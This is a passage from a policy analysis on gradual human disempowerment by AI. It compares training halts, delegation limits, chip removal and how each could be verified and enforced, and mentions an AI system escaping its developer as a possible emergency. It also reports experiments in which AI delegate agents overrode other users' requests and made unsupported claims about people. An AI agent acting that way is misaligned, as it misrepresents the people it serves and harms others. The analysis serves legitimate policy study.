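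This problem will probably grow as models improve. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. If a bank's model eventually judges borrowers better than any officer, a rule that keeps the officers in charge will cost the bank money, on average, when they overrule the model.

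The overseers' skills may also decline. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the fall. But if routine use of AI erodes the skills people need to check it, a law that requires oversight will become less effective over time.

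### One official and 400 decisions

An AI model at a benefits office might decide 400 claims a day, with one official required to approve each decision. If the official has six hours a day for approvals after breaks, meetings and phone calls, each claim gets 54 seconds. That may be enough time to confirm a name and an amount, but not to read medical evidence or call the claimant.

Real organisations have allowed much less time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the official would finish the day's 400 claims in eight minutes. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its process.

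Suppose the model gets 5% of claims wrong, or 20 a day. Suppose an official catches 20% of the errors when spending 54 seconds on each claim, and 90% when spending nine minutes. These rates are invented, but we can use them to compare several ways to organise the work.

| How the office checks claims | Officials needed | Time per claim checked | Errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official checks all 400 | 1 | 54 seconds | 4 |
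| One official checks the 40 that the model is least sure about, which include 12 of the errors | 1 | 9 minutes | About 11 |
| One official checks 40 chosen at random | 1 | 9 minutes | About 2 |
| Ten officials check all 400 | 10 | 9 minutes | 18 |

Officials catch far more errors by checking only the doubtful claims than by glancing at every claim. But the model's confidence then determines which claims they see, so nobody reads the eight wrong decisions a day that it makes with high confidence. Over 220 working days, 1,760 people would receive a wrong decision that no official had examined.

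Checking claims at random catches the fewest errors, but it lets the office measure how well the model works. After a month the official would have read about 800 claims and could estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points. The office's managers could then decide whether to keep the model, and the public could hold them responsible for that choice. This could do more for collective influence than 400 signatures a day, but it does little for an individual claimant who cannot also appeal to a person.

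Employing ten officials comes closest to real human decisions, and the model could still be worth using. If an official needed 20 minutes to decide a claim without AI, the office would previously have employed about 22 people, so employing ten would still save more than half of its staff costs. A law could secure this arrangement by capping the number of claims one person may approve in a day, but Article 14 sets no such cap.

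### What delegation limits do not reach

Even in that well-run office, 12 of the 22 officials lose their jobs, although people still make every decision. A delegation limit keeps people in charge of decisions but doesn't preserve the demand for labour. If most workplaces changed in the same way, wages and income tax would shrink even though everyone had followed the rules, and the state would depend less on its workers.

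A deployment limit could protect more jobs. If the office could use AI for only a fifth of its claims, it would need about 20 officials and would give up most of the savings. A tax could be more flexible. In the earlier example based on Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, when a company replaces a worker, its nine rivals bear 31.5 of the 35 in lost sales. A tax of 31.5 on each automated task would make every company take its rivals' losses into account. But it would prevent only the automation that hurts the companies themselves, so many workers could still lose their jobs.

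Culture is even harder to cover with a delegation limit because there is often no decision to reserve for humans. Nobody hands over authority by listening to an AI-made song or spending an evening with an AI companion. The AI Act contains transparency rules for AI-generated content, and according to the European Parliament briefing, one of them extends from 2 December 2026 to certain systems that were on the market before August. But listeners may still enjoy a song labelled as AI-made. A government could cap the share of AI-made music on streaming services, but that would give it more power over culture, an example of the burden-shifting that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

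A law also cannot easily stop people from following AI advice. It can require a minister to sign a decision personally, but not to form an independent opinion. A minister might ask a model which policy to choose, how to word the bill and how to answer critics, and still legally have made every decision. A voter who asks a chatbot how to vote has likewise still cast their own vote. Banning such questions would interfere with people's freedom to seek information, and enforcing the ban would mean monitoring private conversations.

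Procedures can help a little. An official could record a judgment before seeing the model's answer, which would at least show how often the model changes people's minds. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind with 199 participants and found that making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than showing them explanations did. But participants liked the most effective designs least, so people might avoid them if given the choice.

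### The case for limits

Supporters of limits can answer that no policy needs to reach everything. If the harm is that people lose the power to decide, a rule about who decides addresses it directly. A training halt acts at an earlier stage and takes away the benefits of better models along with the danger. Under a delegation limit, a hospital could use the most capable model available to look for a new drug, and a benefits office could use it to find claimants who had been paid too little, but not to decide appeals. A halt would rule out better models for all three uses.

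Limits also take effect on existing models immediately, whereas a halt does little in its first year, as the earlier comparison illustrated. Governments can introduce limits one field at a time, test them with planted errors, and relax those that prove unnecessary. A mistaken rule on court decisions would do less widespread damage than a mistaken halt, which would affect every field that could have used the next model.

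A training halt would still let people use existing models to replace clerks, write songs and advise ministers, so the gaps in limits on delegation and deployment are not a strong argument for a halt.

The supporters' reply is most convincing for decisions that can be defined in law and that a particular institution has to answer for, such as sentencing a defendant, stopping a family's benefits or ordering an attack. These decisions can often wait a few extra minutes or days, and the public has a strong interest in being able to question whoever made them. The reply is less convincing for a bank's investments, where speed earns money and the important choice may be spread over thousands of small trades.

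Limits also depend on overseers being able to recognise a bad decision, which gets harder with each better model. A halt could protect that ability. If training stopped, the benefits office could spend several years learning its model's typical mistakes and training officials to look for them. With a new model every few months, the officials would always be learning to check a system that the office was about to replace.

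## Could a halt or a delegation limit hold against competition?

If competition drives gradual disempowerment, it will also put pressure on whatever governments do to prevent it. A bank has a reason to evade any rule that makes it keep its loan officers if keeping them loses it business, and a country that falls behind by obeying a training halt has a reason to train models in secret.

### Two banks and a penalty

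Suppose two rival banks, A and B, each decide whether to keep people in charge of lending or delegate it to AI. The payoffs below are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps people in charge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people in charge** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If bank B keeps its people in charge, bank A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by not delegating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by not delegating. Delegating is better by 1 in both cases, so both banks do it and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to delegate would not help, because each bank would gain by breaking it.

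A penalty on delegation larger than 1 makes each bank better off keeping people in charge, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, a bank that delegates alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, less than the 3 it would get if it kept its people too. If both delegate, each gets 0.5, less than the 1 it would get by keeping its people while its rival delegated.

As AI improves, regulators need a larger penalty to deter delegation. Let *a* be the competitive advantage from delegating, so that a lone delegator gets 3 + *a* and its rival gets 2 − *a*. A bank gains *a* by delegating whatever its rival does, so the penalty has to exceed *a*. Inspectors will miss some violations, and if banks expect to be caught with probability *q*, the fine has to exceed *a*/*q*.

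| Advantage from delegating (*a*) | Lone delegator gets | Its rival gets | Fine needed if inspectors catch everyone | Fine needed if they catch one in four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | More than 1 | More than 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | More than 2 | More than 8 |
| 3 | 6 | −1 | More than 3 | More than 12 |

If the largest fine that courts will uphold is 10 and inspectors catch one violation in four, the expected penalty is 2.5. If *a* starts at 1 and rises by 0.5 a year, the limit stops working after three years. A training halt that held *a* at 1 would keep the same fine effective, which is a good reason to combine the two policies. The halt would not be enough by itself, because both banks would still delegate without a penalty.

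Delegation limits could help a halt in return. Organisations that keep people able to do the work depend less on AI and pay its developers less, so fewer of these organisations would fight a halt. But the two policies compete for political support, and a government that has spent years negotiating a halt may think it has dealt with the problem. Better tools for existing models could raise *a* during a halt, so regulators would probably still have to raise the fine, though more slowly than without one.

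The game assumes that both banks lose if both delegate. But better AI might make lending so much cheaper that each bank's payoff would exceed 3 when both delegated. The banks would then lobby together against the limit. Any loss of influence would fall on their staff and customers, so a limit would need support from those people.

A limit on delegation should hold better in courts and benefits offices, where competition is much weaker, than in armies or exporting companies. A country with human judges does not lose many exports to a country with automated courts, so *a* may be small for courts, apart from the savings on salaries.

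### When the players are states

Within a country, a regulator can impose the penalty. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers this the easier case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which examines "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. His main concern is losing control of superintelligent AI, and he sets mass unemployment aside, so his conclusions apply only partly to gradual disempowerment.

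No body has authority over states the way a regulator does over banks, and Carlsmith doubts that creating one would be desirable. But he disputes the common view that an AI race between states must be a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence alone, 60% if its rival builds it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

If a country values extinction at 0, a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at *v*, and a shared future halfway between the last two, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Restraint is better whenever *v* is above about 0.11. The country would therefore prefer to hold back if its rival did, unless it thought a future led by the rival was almost as bad as extinction.

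Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each player is willing to cooperate if confident that the other will. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can then be self-fulfilling, because a government that assumes its rival will race has a reason to race too. He also acknowledges that leaders who do not believe in the danger may race regardless of what others do.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to fit into a stag hunt. In Carlsmith's example, a country that races alone puts its own people's lives at risk. But delegating alone makes a country richer and stronger at first, and its citizens lose influence later. Governments that feared only gradual disempowerment would probably be in the banks' position, but without a regulator. Fear of extinction could therefore sustain a halt better than fear of gradual disempowerment.

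States do deal with each other repeatedly, which helps. Suppose two countries keep people in charge until one of them delegates, after which both delegate permanently. The country that breaks the agreement gets 3 + *a* for one year and 2 in every later year, instead of 3 every year. A country does not gain by breaking the agreement if it values next year's payoff at least *a*/(1 + *a*) times as much as this year's. That fraction is a half when *a* is 1 and three quarters when *a* is 3, so better AI makes this kind of agreement harder to sustain too. Each country must also be able to see what the other is doing.

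One country could instead halt alone. Barnett and Scher suggest that the United States could stop first, making a sacrifice to show that it took the danger seriously, and use its lead to negotiate. They do not expect a domestic halt to be stable for long, because other countries would keep advancing. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead", and it can last only as long as the lead does. Raschka estimates that the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind the best public closed models.

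A halt in one country might not limit the AI available there. If American developers stopped training, American banks could download newer Chinese models. A national delegation limit would apply to those banks wherever their models came from, but they could still lose business to foreign competitors.

Each state also gains when its rivals hold back. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that Beijing was complying, or whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Carlsmith thinks that democracies could lose some or all of their lead over authoritarian countries by holding back, and that people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit it.

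Even if a halt could be verified, the United States and China would still have to agree on who should be ahead when the race stops. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the two countries delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A attracts China by giving Chinese companies time to catch up, which would probably make it unacceptable in Washington. But a deal that kept a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing.

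Even if negotiators solved this problem, Plan A would not prevent AI from replacing people. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Plan A is milder than a halt at today's frontier because it lets capability rise under a ceiling. But two governments could cooperate closely for a decade to avert a catastrophe and still leave most of their citizens without economic influence.

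### What inspectors could see

Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare for a halt before agreeing that one is necessary. They propose an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide. Building it would not commit anyone to using it. It could have several levels, so governments could stop some activities and allow others.

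Governments might have to use the off switch in an emergency, such as an AI system escaping from its developer, before the short-term pause and the long moratorium. Barnett and Scher cite the treaties on biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as partial precedents, but acknowledge that AI would be much more useful to the countries giving it up and might need closer monitoring.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a follow-up by the agenda's first author, describes how such a regime could work. States would prohibit training runs above a set threshold of computing power and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that could undermine the threshold, and inspect one another.

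Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it. Barnett's plan takes advantage of this difference by letting people keep using existing models, partly to make the halt less costly. His inspectors would therefore have no reason to interfere with a bank's lending model.

Some of the inspectors' tools do not exist yet. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large-scale AI activity:

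- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure signals such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each method is meant to provide evidence largely independently of the others. The methods that rely on people could start relatively soon, but states could probably evade the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. The proposals cover activity that uses thousands of chips for months, and deliberately exclude anything smaller.

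Finding hidden chips is a separate problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because secret data centres appear difficult to detect. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*. If the world had 10 million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model. A secret project would still have to gather enough of them in one place or train across scattered sites.

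Delegation leaves much less physical evidence. Inspectors might confirm that a data centre was running a lending model, but not whether a loan officer read its answers before signing them. The table's comparisons of the policies are inferences from how each would work.

| | Training halt | End to advanced chip production | Delegation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | A few frontier developers, and anyone else with thousands of chips | A few manufacturers and their suppliers, and owners of existing chips if governments collect them | Millions of organisations |
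| What inspectors can check | Chips, data centres, power use and staff | Factories, equipment and sales records | Decision records, time per case and responses to planted errors |
| Easiest way to cheat | Hidden chips and secret research | Hoarding chips | Having a person sign whatever the model suggests |
| Who could enforce it | States inspecting one another | States inspecting one another | National regulators, many of which already inspect banks and hospitals |
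| What one violation does | May produce a model that anyone can copy | Adds to a hidden stock of chips | Lets one organisation undercut its rivals |
| What weakens it over time | Better algorithms and the spread of chips | The spread of manufacturing knowledge | A growing advantage from delegating, and the loss of human skills |

To deter a violation, a penalty must exceed the violator's gain divided by the chance of being caught, so violations that are harder to detect need larger penalties. If inspectors catch nine in ten illegal training runs, the penalty has to be only slightly more than 1.1 times the gain. If they catch one in twenty disguised delegations, it has to be more than 20 times the gain. Planted errors and limits on cases per person could help inspectors catch more disguised delegations in a large bank, but would hardly help in a three-person firm. Penalties may also fail to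 enforce a training halt, because the gain from a secret frontier model could be enormous and a powerful state may not fear any penalty.

Delegation can also make an off switch harder to use. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI among fifteen developments that could prevent governments from restraining it, and he classes that dependence as difficult to reverse. A delegation limit adopted now could therefore keep a later halt politically possible, even if the limit eventually failed.

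### How long training would stay visible

Inspectors can see frontier training because it uses so many chips, but better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, if the leading developer stopped, a rival with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years. Barnett gives estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, and at the top of that range the rival could catch up much sooner.

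| Rate of algorithmic progress | Catch-up time with 10% of the leader's computing power | With 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |
| Falls 60-fold a year | 7 months | 13 months |

These times assume that the rival starts with the leader's algorithms and that progress continues at the same rate. A halt would probably slow progress, because researchers need computing power for their experiments, but progress might speed up if AI could do much of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining a halt for at least a few years. He thinks secret research is a serious obstacle to a halt lasting decades and might make one impossible.

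A longer halt would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. He thinks the number who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them unnoticed. But states might refuse to open classified programmes to inspectors, and interviews would achieve little once AI could do the research itself.

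Small breaches of a halt matter less if the danger is gradual disempowerment than they do in Carlsmith's scenarios, where one secret model could be enough to cause a catastrophe. A secret model could not take over a country's lending, because the developer would have to sell it to banks and run it for them at scale, and somebody would notice. A halt that slowed secret projects without stopping all of them could therefore still protect loan officers from being replaced. The main exceptions are a government that used a secret model in its own army and ministries, and a developer that published its model's weights.

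### Removing the chips

In his April 2026 post *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger proposes that governments close the few factories that make advanced AI chips and collect the chips already in use. This would address both training and delegation. He argues that it would give governments an alternative to unrestricted AI and to watching what everybody does on their computers.

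Krueger writes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips, with Samsung and Intel perhaps a few years behind. TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using lenses from the German company Zeiss. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back undeclared chips, perhaps well above market price. Countries would check that others were complying, and might have to monitor former industry workers.

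In the banks' game, fewer chips would reduce *a* by making AI more expensive to run. A regulator would not have to visit every bank, because at many of them people would cost less than AI. A training halt cannot reduce *a*, and a delegation limit can reduce it only through fines.

Krueger's proposal that countries give up their AI chips would also make cheating more valuable. If most countries complied, a country that had hidden 100,000 chips would have an advantage it doesn't have today. Krueger accepts that some chips would escape, and that the plan becomes less effective as chips spread and downloadable models improve. He thinks other countries might join if the United States and China reached an agreement, and he identifies the United States as the main obstacle. His plan would require more trust between rivals than a training halt, because each would be giving up AI it already used.

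### Whether enforcement would disempower citizens

Mattila objects that a ban would give governments extraordinary power. This objection is especially serious here because a halt that left citizens powerless against their own state would cause part of the harm it was meant to prevent.

Carlsmith's most prominent worry about restraint is also that it could concentrate power. He is less concerned about ordinary domestic regulation, since an aviation regulator, for example, can certify aircraft without building or owning any. Rival states have no comparable neutral body to regulate them, so they might merge AI development into one international project, or one country might use military dominance to enforce the rules on the others. He also writes that the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research would quickly become "extremely scary".

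Scott Alexander replies to a narrower version of the objection in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), a defence of Plan A. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. He compares this to American rules on addictive medicines, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a police state. He estimates that the plan would move chip companies from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in regulatory burden. He also notes that the US government quietly adopted several checks on chip buyers in January 2026.

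Alexander admits that the plan has larger drawbacks. It would ban training new open-weight models after 2030, and governments might have to tax consumer hardware if production grew quickly. To spread power, the plan would require companies to publish the research behind their models so that others could build comparable ones. He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publication requirement. That seems more dangerous than the inspections, because it would leave AI in the hands of a few companies that the state could control.

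Plan A would also eventually let either the United States or China shut down the chips it covers at any time. If another country's banks and hospitals depended on those chips, either government could threaten to cut them off. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Carlsmith mentions independent oversight bodies, transparency requirements and rules that expire unless governments renew them. These safeguards could make abuse harder, but they depend on governments continuing to respect them.

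Supporters of a halt also argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate power in whichever company or government won. Barnett and Scher believe that a multilateral treaty with the same duties for everyone would carry less risk of authoritarian control than a US government project to dominate AI. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in as high for the US project and medium for a halt. But they also rate it as medium under today's light regulation, so by their assessment a halt would not clearly reduce this risk from its present level.

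The power needed to enforce a halt depends largely on how long it must last. Registering chip factories and inspecting large data centres would affect few people directly. Monitoring researchers for decades would be much more intrusive, and governments would face more pressure to do it as algorithms improved. Delegation limits have a similar problem, because applying them to every small firm and home computer would require more surveillance than inspecting data centres.

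The state now needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and that need restrains it. These powers would be more dangerous if the state gained them after AI had replaced most of those people. Governments that wanted a halt would therefore have good reason to start by limiting delegation to AI in the police, the army and the agency that enforced the halt.

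## What would a halt cost, and when could it end?

How long governments would have to enforce a halt depends on what they are waiting for. If the aim is to make AI systems safe, developers could resume training once they had good evidence that the next system would do what they intended. Lifland wants many years of slowdown but does specify what people must achieve in that time: high confidence that they know how to align superintelligent AI.

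Before ending a halt meant to prevent gradual disempowerment, governments would need evidence that banks, courts and ministries would keep serving people they no longer needed. Safety tests of the next system would not be enough, because a bank can replace its loan officers with a model that has passed every test.

### What would have to be true before training resumed

Kulveit and colleagues set no conditions for ending a halt, but their research questions and goals suggest some. They ask at what tipping points people's influence becomes badly compromised. They also want institutions that can survive human obsolescence, and ways to strengthen human influence. The table turns these into conditions, and its last two columns are this report's analysis.

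| Condition | Evidence that could satisfy it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Governments know where the tipping points are | Cases in which organisations or regions came close to one and recovered | Researchers may be able to locate a tipping point only after a society has passed it |
| Institutions serve people they do not economically need | Decades of good treatment in places that could have afforded to neglect such people | Every existing society still needs most of its people |
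| People have tested ways to keep their influence | Officials who regularly catch planted errors, and organisations that can still take work back from AI | A method that works with today's models may fail with better ones |

The last condition is the easiest to test. A government could require officials to catch 90% of planted errors for three years before training resumed. But being able to act is not enough if officials don't understand what their actions would do. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* notes that a remote control for the universe would give its owner little power if nobody explained the buttons.

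Officials who can check today's model may be unable to check the next one. A government could therefore end the halt in steps, raising the cap on capability slightly, repeating the tests, and raising the cap again only if officials still passed. This would work badly if developers published the weights at each step, because nobody could withdraw a model that officials turned out to be unable to check.

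Showing that institutions would serve people they do not need is much harder. Many countries treat pensioners well, which is encouraging, but pensioners vote, their children work, and the state still needs the people who run the pension system. Nobody can observe how a state treats a population it does not need until such a state exists, and the halt is meant to prevent that.

A country could first let AI run most of one town's services for ten years and see whether the residents could still change how the town worked. Success there would be weak evidence about a whole country, because a national government that still needed its citizens could intervene if the experiment went wrong.

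If no possible evidence could satisfy the conditions for ending a halt, the argument supports a permanent ban, which some people are prepared for. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a plan for a global pause, ideally lasting decades, in which people would research alignment or ways to increase human intelligence, or "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Advocates who base a halt on gradual disempowerment need to say whether they want a pause or a ban, because many voters who would accept five years without better models might reject a permanent ban.

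A weaker condition would avoid this problem. Governments could let training resume once people had shown they could take powers back from AI, even if nobody could prove that institutions would always serve them. This would leave some risk, but societies have never had a guarantee that their institutions would keep working.

### What governments could do with the time

Kulveit and colleagues call for faster and more representative democratic processes, but a careful process can be slow. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people began discussing abortion law in November 2016, and the referendum took place in May 2018. AI companies can release several generations of models in 18 months. A training halt would give assemblies like this time to decide which powers people should keep, before a new model changed the decision they faced.

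Other repairs might take longer. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* describes a possible decline in the organisations that connect citizens to the state, such as unions, churches and the local press. Membership increasingly means paying a fee instead of taking part. Rebuilding these organisations might take a generation, and a halt alone would not give people a reason to start.

Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, which would argue for individual people's interests while keeping up with other AI systems. A shopkeeper's delegate might negotiate with the bank's lending model, and a voter's might read every bill before parliament. The idea is attractive because people could keep some influence without working at AI's pace.

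Early experiments suggest that giving everyone an AI delegate can produce poor results for the group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve everyone. The experiments tested five frontier models in 77 scenarios, in which users competed for a shared resource but could reach useful compromises.

In one group of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI jobs. With a coordinator, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the value of the best possible plan. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they could not. In teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

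The delegates sometimes misrepresented their users or interfered with other users. When agents arranged shared meals and trips, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, an agent made a claim about a person that it had no evidence for. Opus 5, one of the models tested, identified these fabrications, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.

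Paliskara and colleagues also found ways to improve the results. In scenarios where patients' agents competed for appointments at a full clinic, stricter instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For shared orders, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded when software stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without that change.

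The coordinator's advantage is a problem for anyone who hopes delegates will preserve human influence. A single agent that serves a whole country might allocate resources more efficiently, but whoever wrote its instructions would decide whose requests mattered. The researchers could score the outcomes because each job had a known value, whereas citizens disagree about what a good outcome is. Better rules are more promising, since they also improved results and let people keep separate agents.

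Delegates may also make the same mistakes as one another because they run on the same models. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a one-sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, so a person in this case would have done better without a delegate.

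Small differences between agents can help a group complete more jobs, though not with every model. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running OpenAI's Sol model completed 5.1 on average when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions, and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Google's Gemini improved similarly, but Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice in every condition.

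Even good AI delegates could crowd people out. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* observes that when people use AI to send applications and messages, competitors multiply even if the number of people stays the same. If every citizen's delegate commented on every bill, officials would probably need AI to read the comments, and people might take no part in the exchange.

Researchers could do most of this work with existing models, so they could begin without a halt, but a halt would keep their results from going out of date so quickly. A halt could help less with the broadest item on Kulveit and colleagues' agenda, "ecosystem alignment", the study of how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems serving human interests. Nobody yet has a clear picture of what success in ecosystem alignment would look like, or can therefore estimate how many years the research needs.

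### What delay would cost

A halt would delay any medicines that better AI could produce. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*). If better models could have prevented 1% of these deaths, each year of delay would result in about 620,000 preventable deaths. The number might be lower in the early years of a halt, because researchers could still use existing models and new treatments would need long clinical trials anyway. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates.

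He argues that the larger benefits of superintelligence could justify a great deal of risk. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so for any *x* below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

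Gradual disempowerment fits this calculation poorly, because people may survive it. Suppose people still received the new medicine and lived 1,400 years, but their lives were only a tenth as good as life today. Those years would be equivalent to 140 years at today's quality, more than the 40 they have now. By this measure, relative disempowerment would almost never justify giving up superintelligence. Absolute disempowerment still could, because people who cannot afford food would not live that long.

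In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticises Bostrom for measuring the choice in a way that leaves out future generations and what people actually want. He thinks most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. These objections matter even more for gradual disempowerment, because most of the people who would live without influence have not been born. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people, and that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy.

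His model also shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the risk starts at 40%, research reduces it by a tenth each year, and one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime. If society launches immediately, a typical person has a 60% chance of living to enjoy the benefits. If society waits seven years, about 16% of people die first, but the chance still rises to 68%. If research reduces the risk by only 1% a year, waiting five years lowers the chance to 55%. A long halt is therefore worthwhile only if research reduces the risk fast enough, and research on whole societies could easily be slow.

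For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers have the actual system. His proposal is closer to a limit on deployment than to a halt in training. It would also leave capable systems unused just when companies had the most to gain from using them, so it would work against gradual disempowerment only if governments could hold deployment back.

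A halt would hurt some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason than the young and healthy to want superintelligence soon. Young people would live longest with any loss of human influence, but a government that halted training for their sake would be asking some sick people to give up their best chance of a cure.

A halt would probably slow economic growth too. If better AI would have raised growth from 2% to 4% a year, a ten-year halt would leave the economy about 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Most people might have received little of the difference if labour's share of income was falling, but governments could have taxed the extra income to pay for healthcare or a basic income.

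Investors would feel the effect sooner. Optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains in the year to September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). A halt could therefore reduce the value of many people's pensions, and those losses might lead governments to abandon it before it achieved anything.

### Whether training would ever start again

Matthew Barnett, who thinks peaceful disempowerment could be good, warned in 2023 that a pause might never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Some moratoriums have been short, such as scientists' 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But Germany's 2011 suspension of some of its nuclear power, which was meant to last three months, became part of a permanent phase-out.

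Barnett's main argument was that governments would extend a pause by default, because nobody can strictly prove an AI system safe. He also expected people who feared for their jobs to take over a pause that began for other reasons. If gradual disempowerment is the reason for the halt, those people would have the strongest case for extending it, because the next model would threaten their jobs however safe it was.

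*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues that AI progress depends on faster chips and rising investment, and that investment relies on momentum. It says a pause would end that momentum and probably cause an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and so concludes that now may be humanity's best chance to build it.

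This account leaves out better algorithms. If they improved during a halt at a quarter of the pace in the estimate Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance would halve every 32 months. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $74 million after ten years, which investors could fund even if they were less enthusiastic about AI than they are now. Cheaper training makes a permanent end to AI less likely, but it also makes a halt harder to enforce.

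The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks a halt is unlikely to become permanent. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares the worry to a burning person refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget it. Later generations could also repeal a halt, whereas people who had passed the point of no return could not regain their influence by voting. This is a strong reply as long as the powers used to enforce the halt do not become permanent.

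Ending a halt suddenly could be dangerous. Bostrom warns that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively when the pause ended. In the earlier worked example, organisations have delegated 25.8% of decisions after a five-year halt, and delegation is rising by about 2 percentage points a year. If developers could immediately release models able to make 80% of decisions, delegation would at first rise by about 8 points a year. Institutions that had adapted to the old models would have little time to adapt again, which is another reason to end a halt in steps.

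### If nobody can see the point of no return

If people lost influence slowly and visibly, governments would have a good reason to wait before halting frontier AI development. They could measure the loss, keep the benefits of better AI, and act only if the danger proved real. Waiting is much riskier if people can recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

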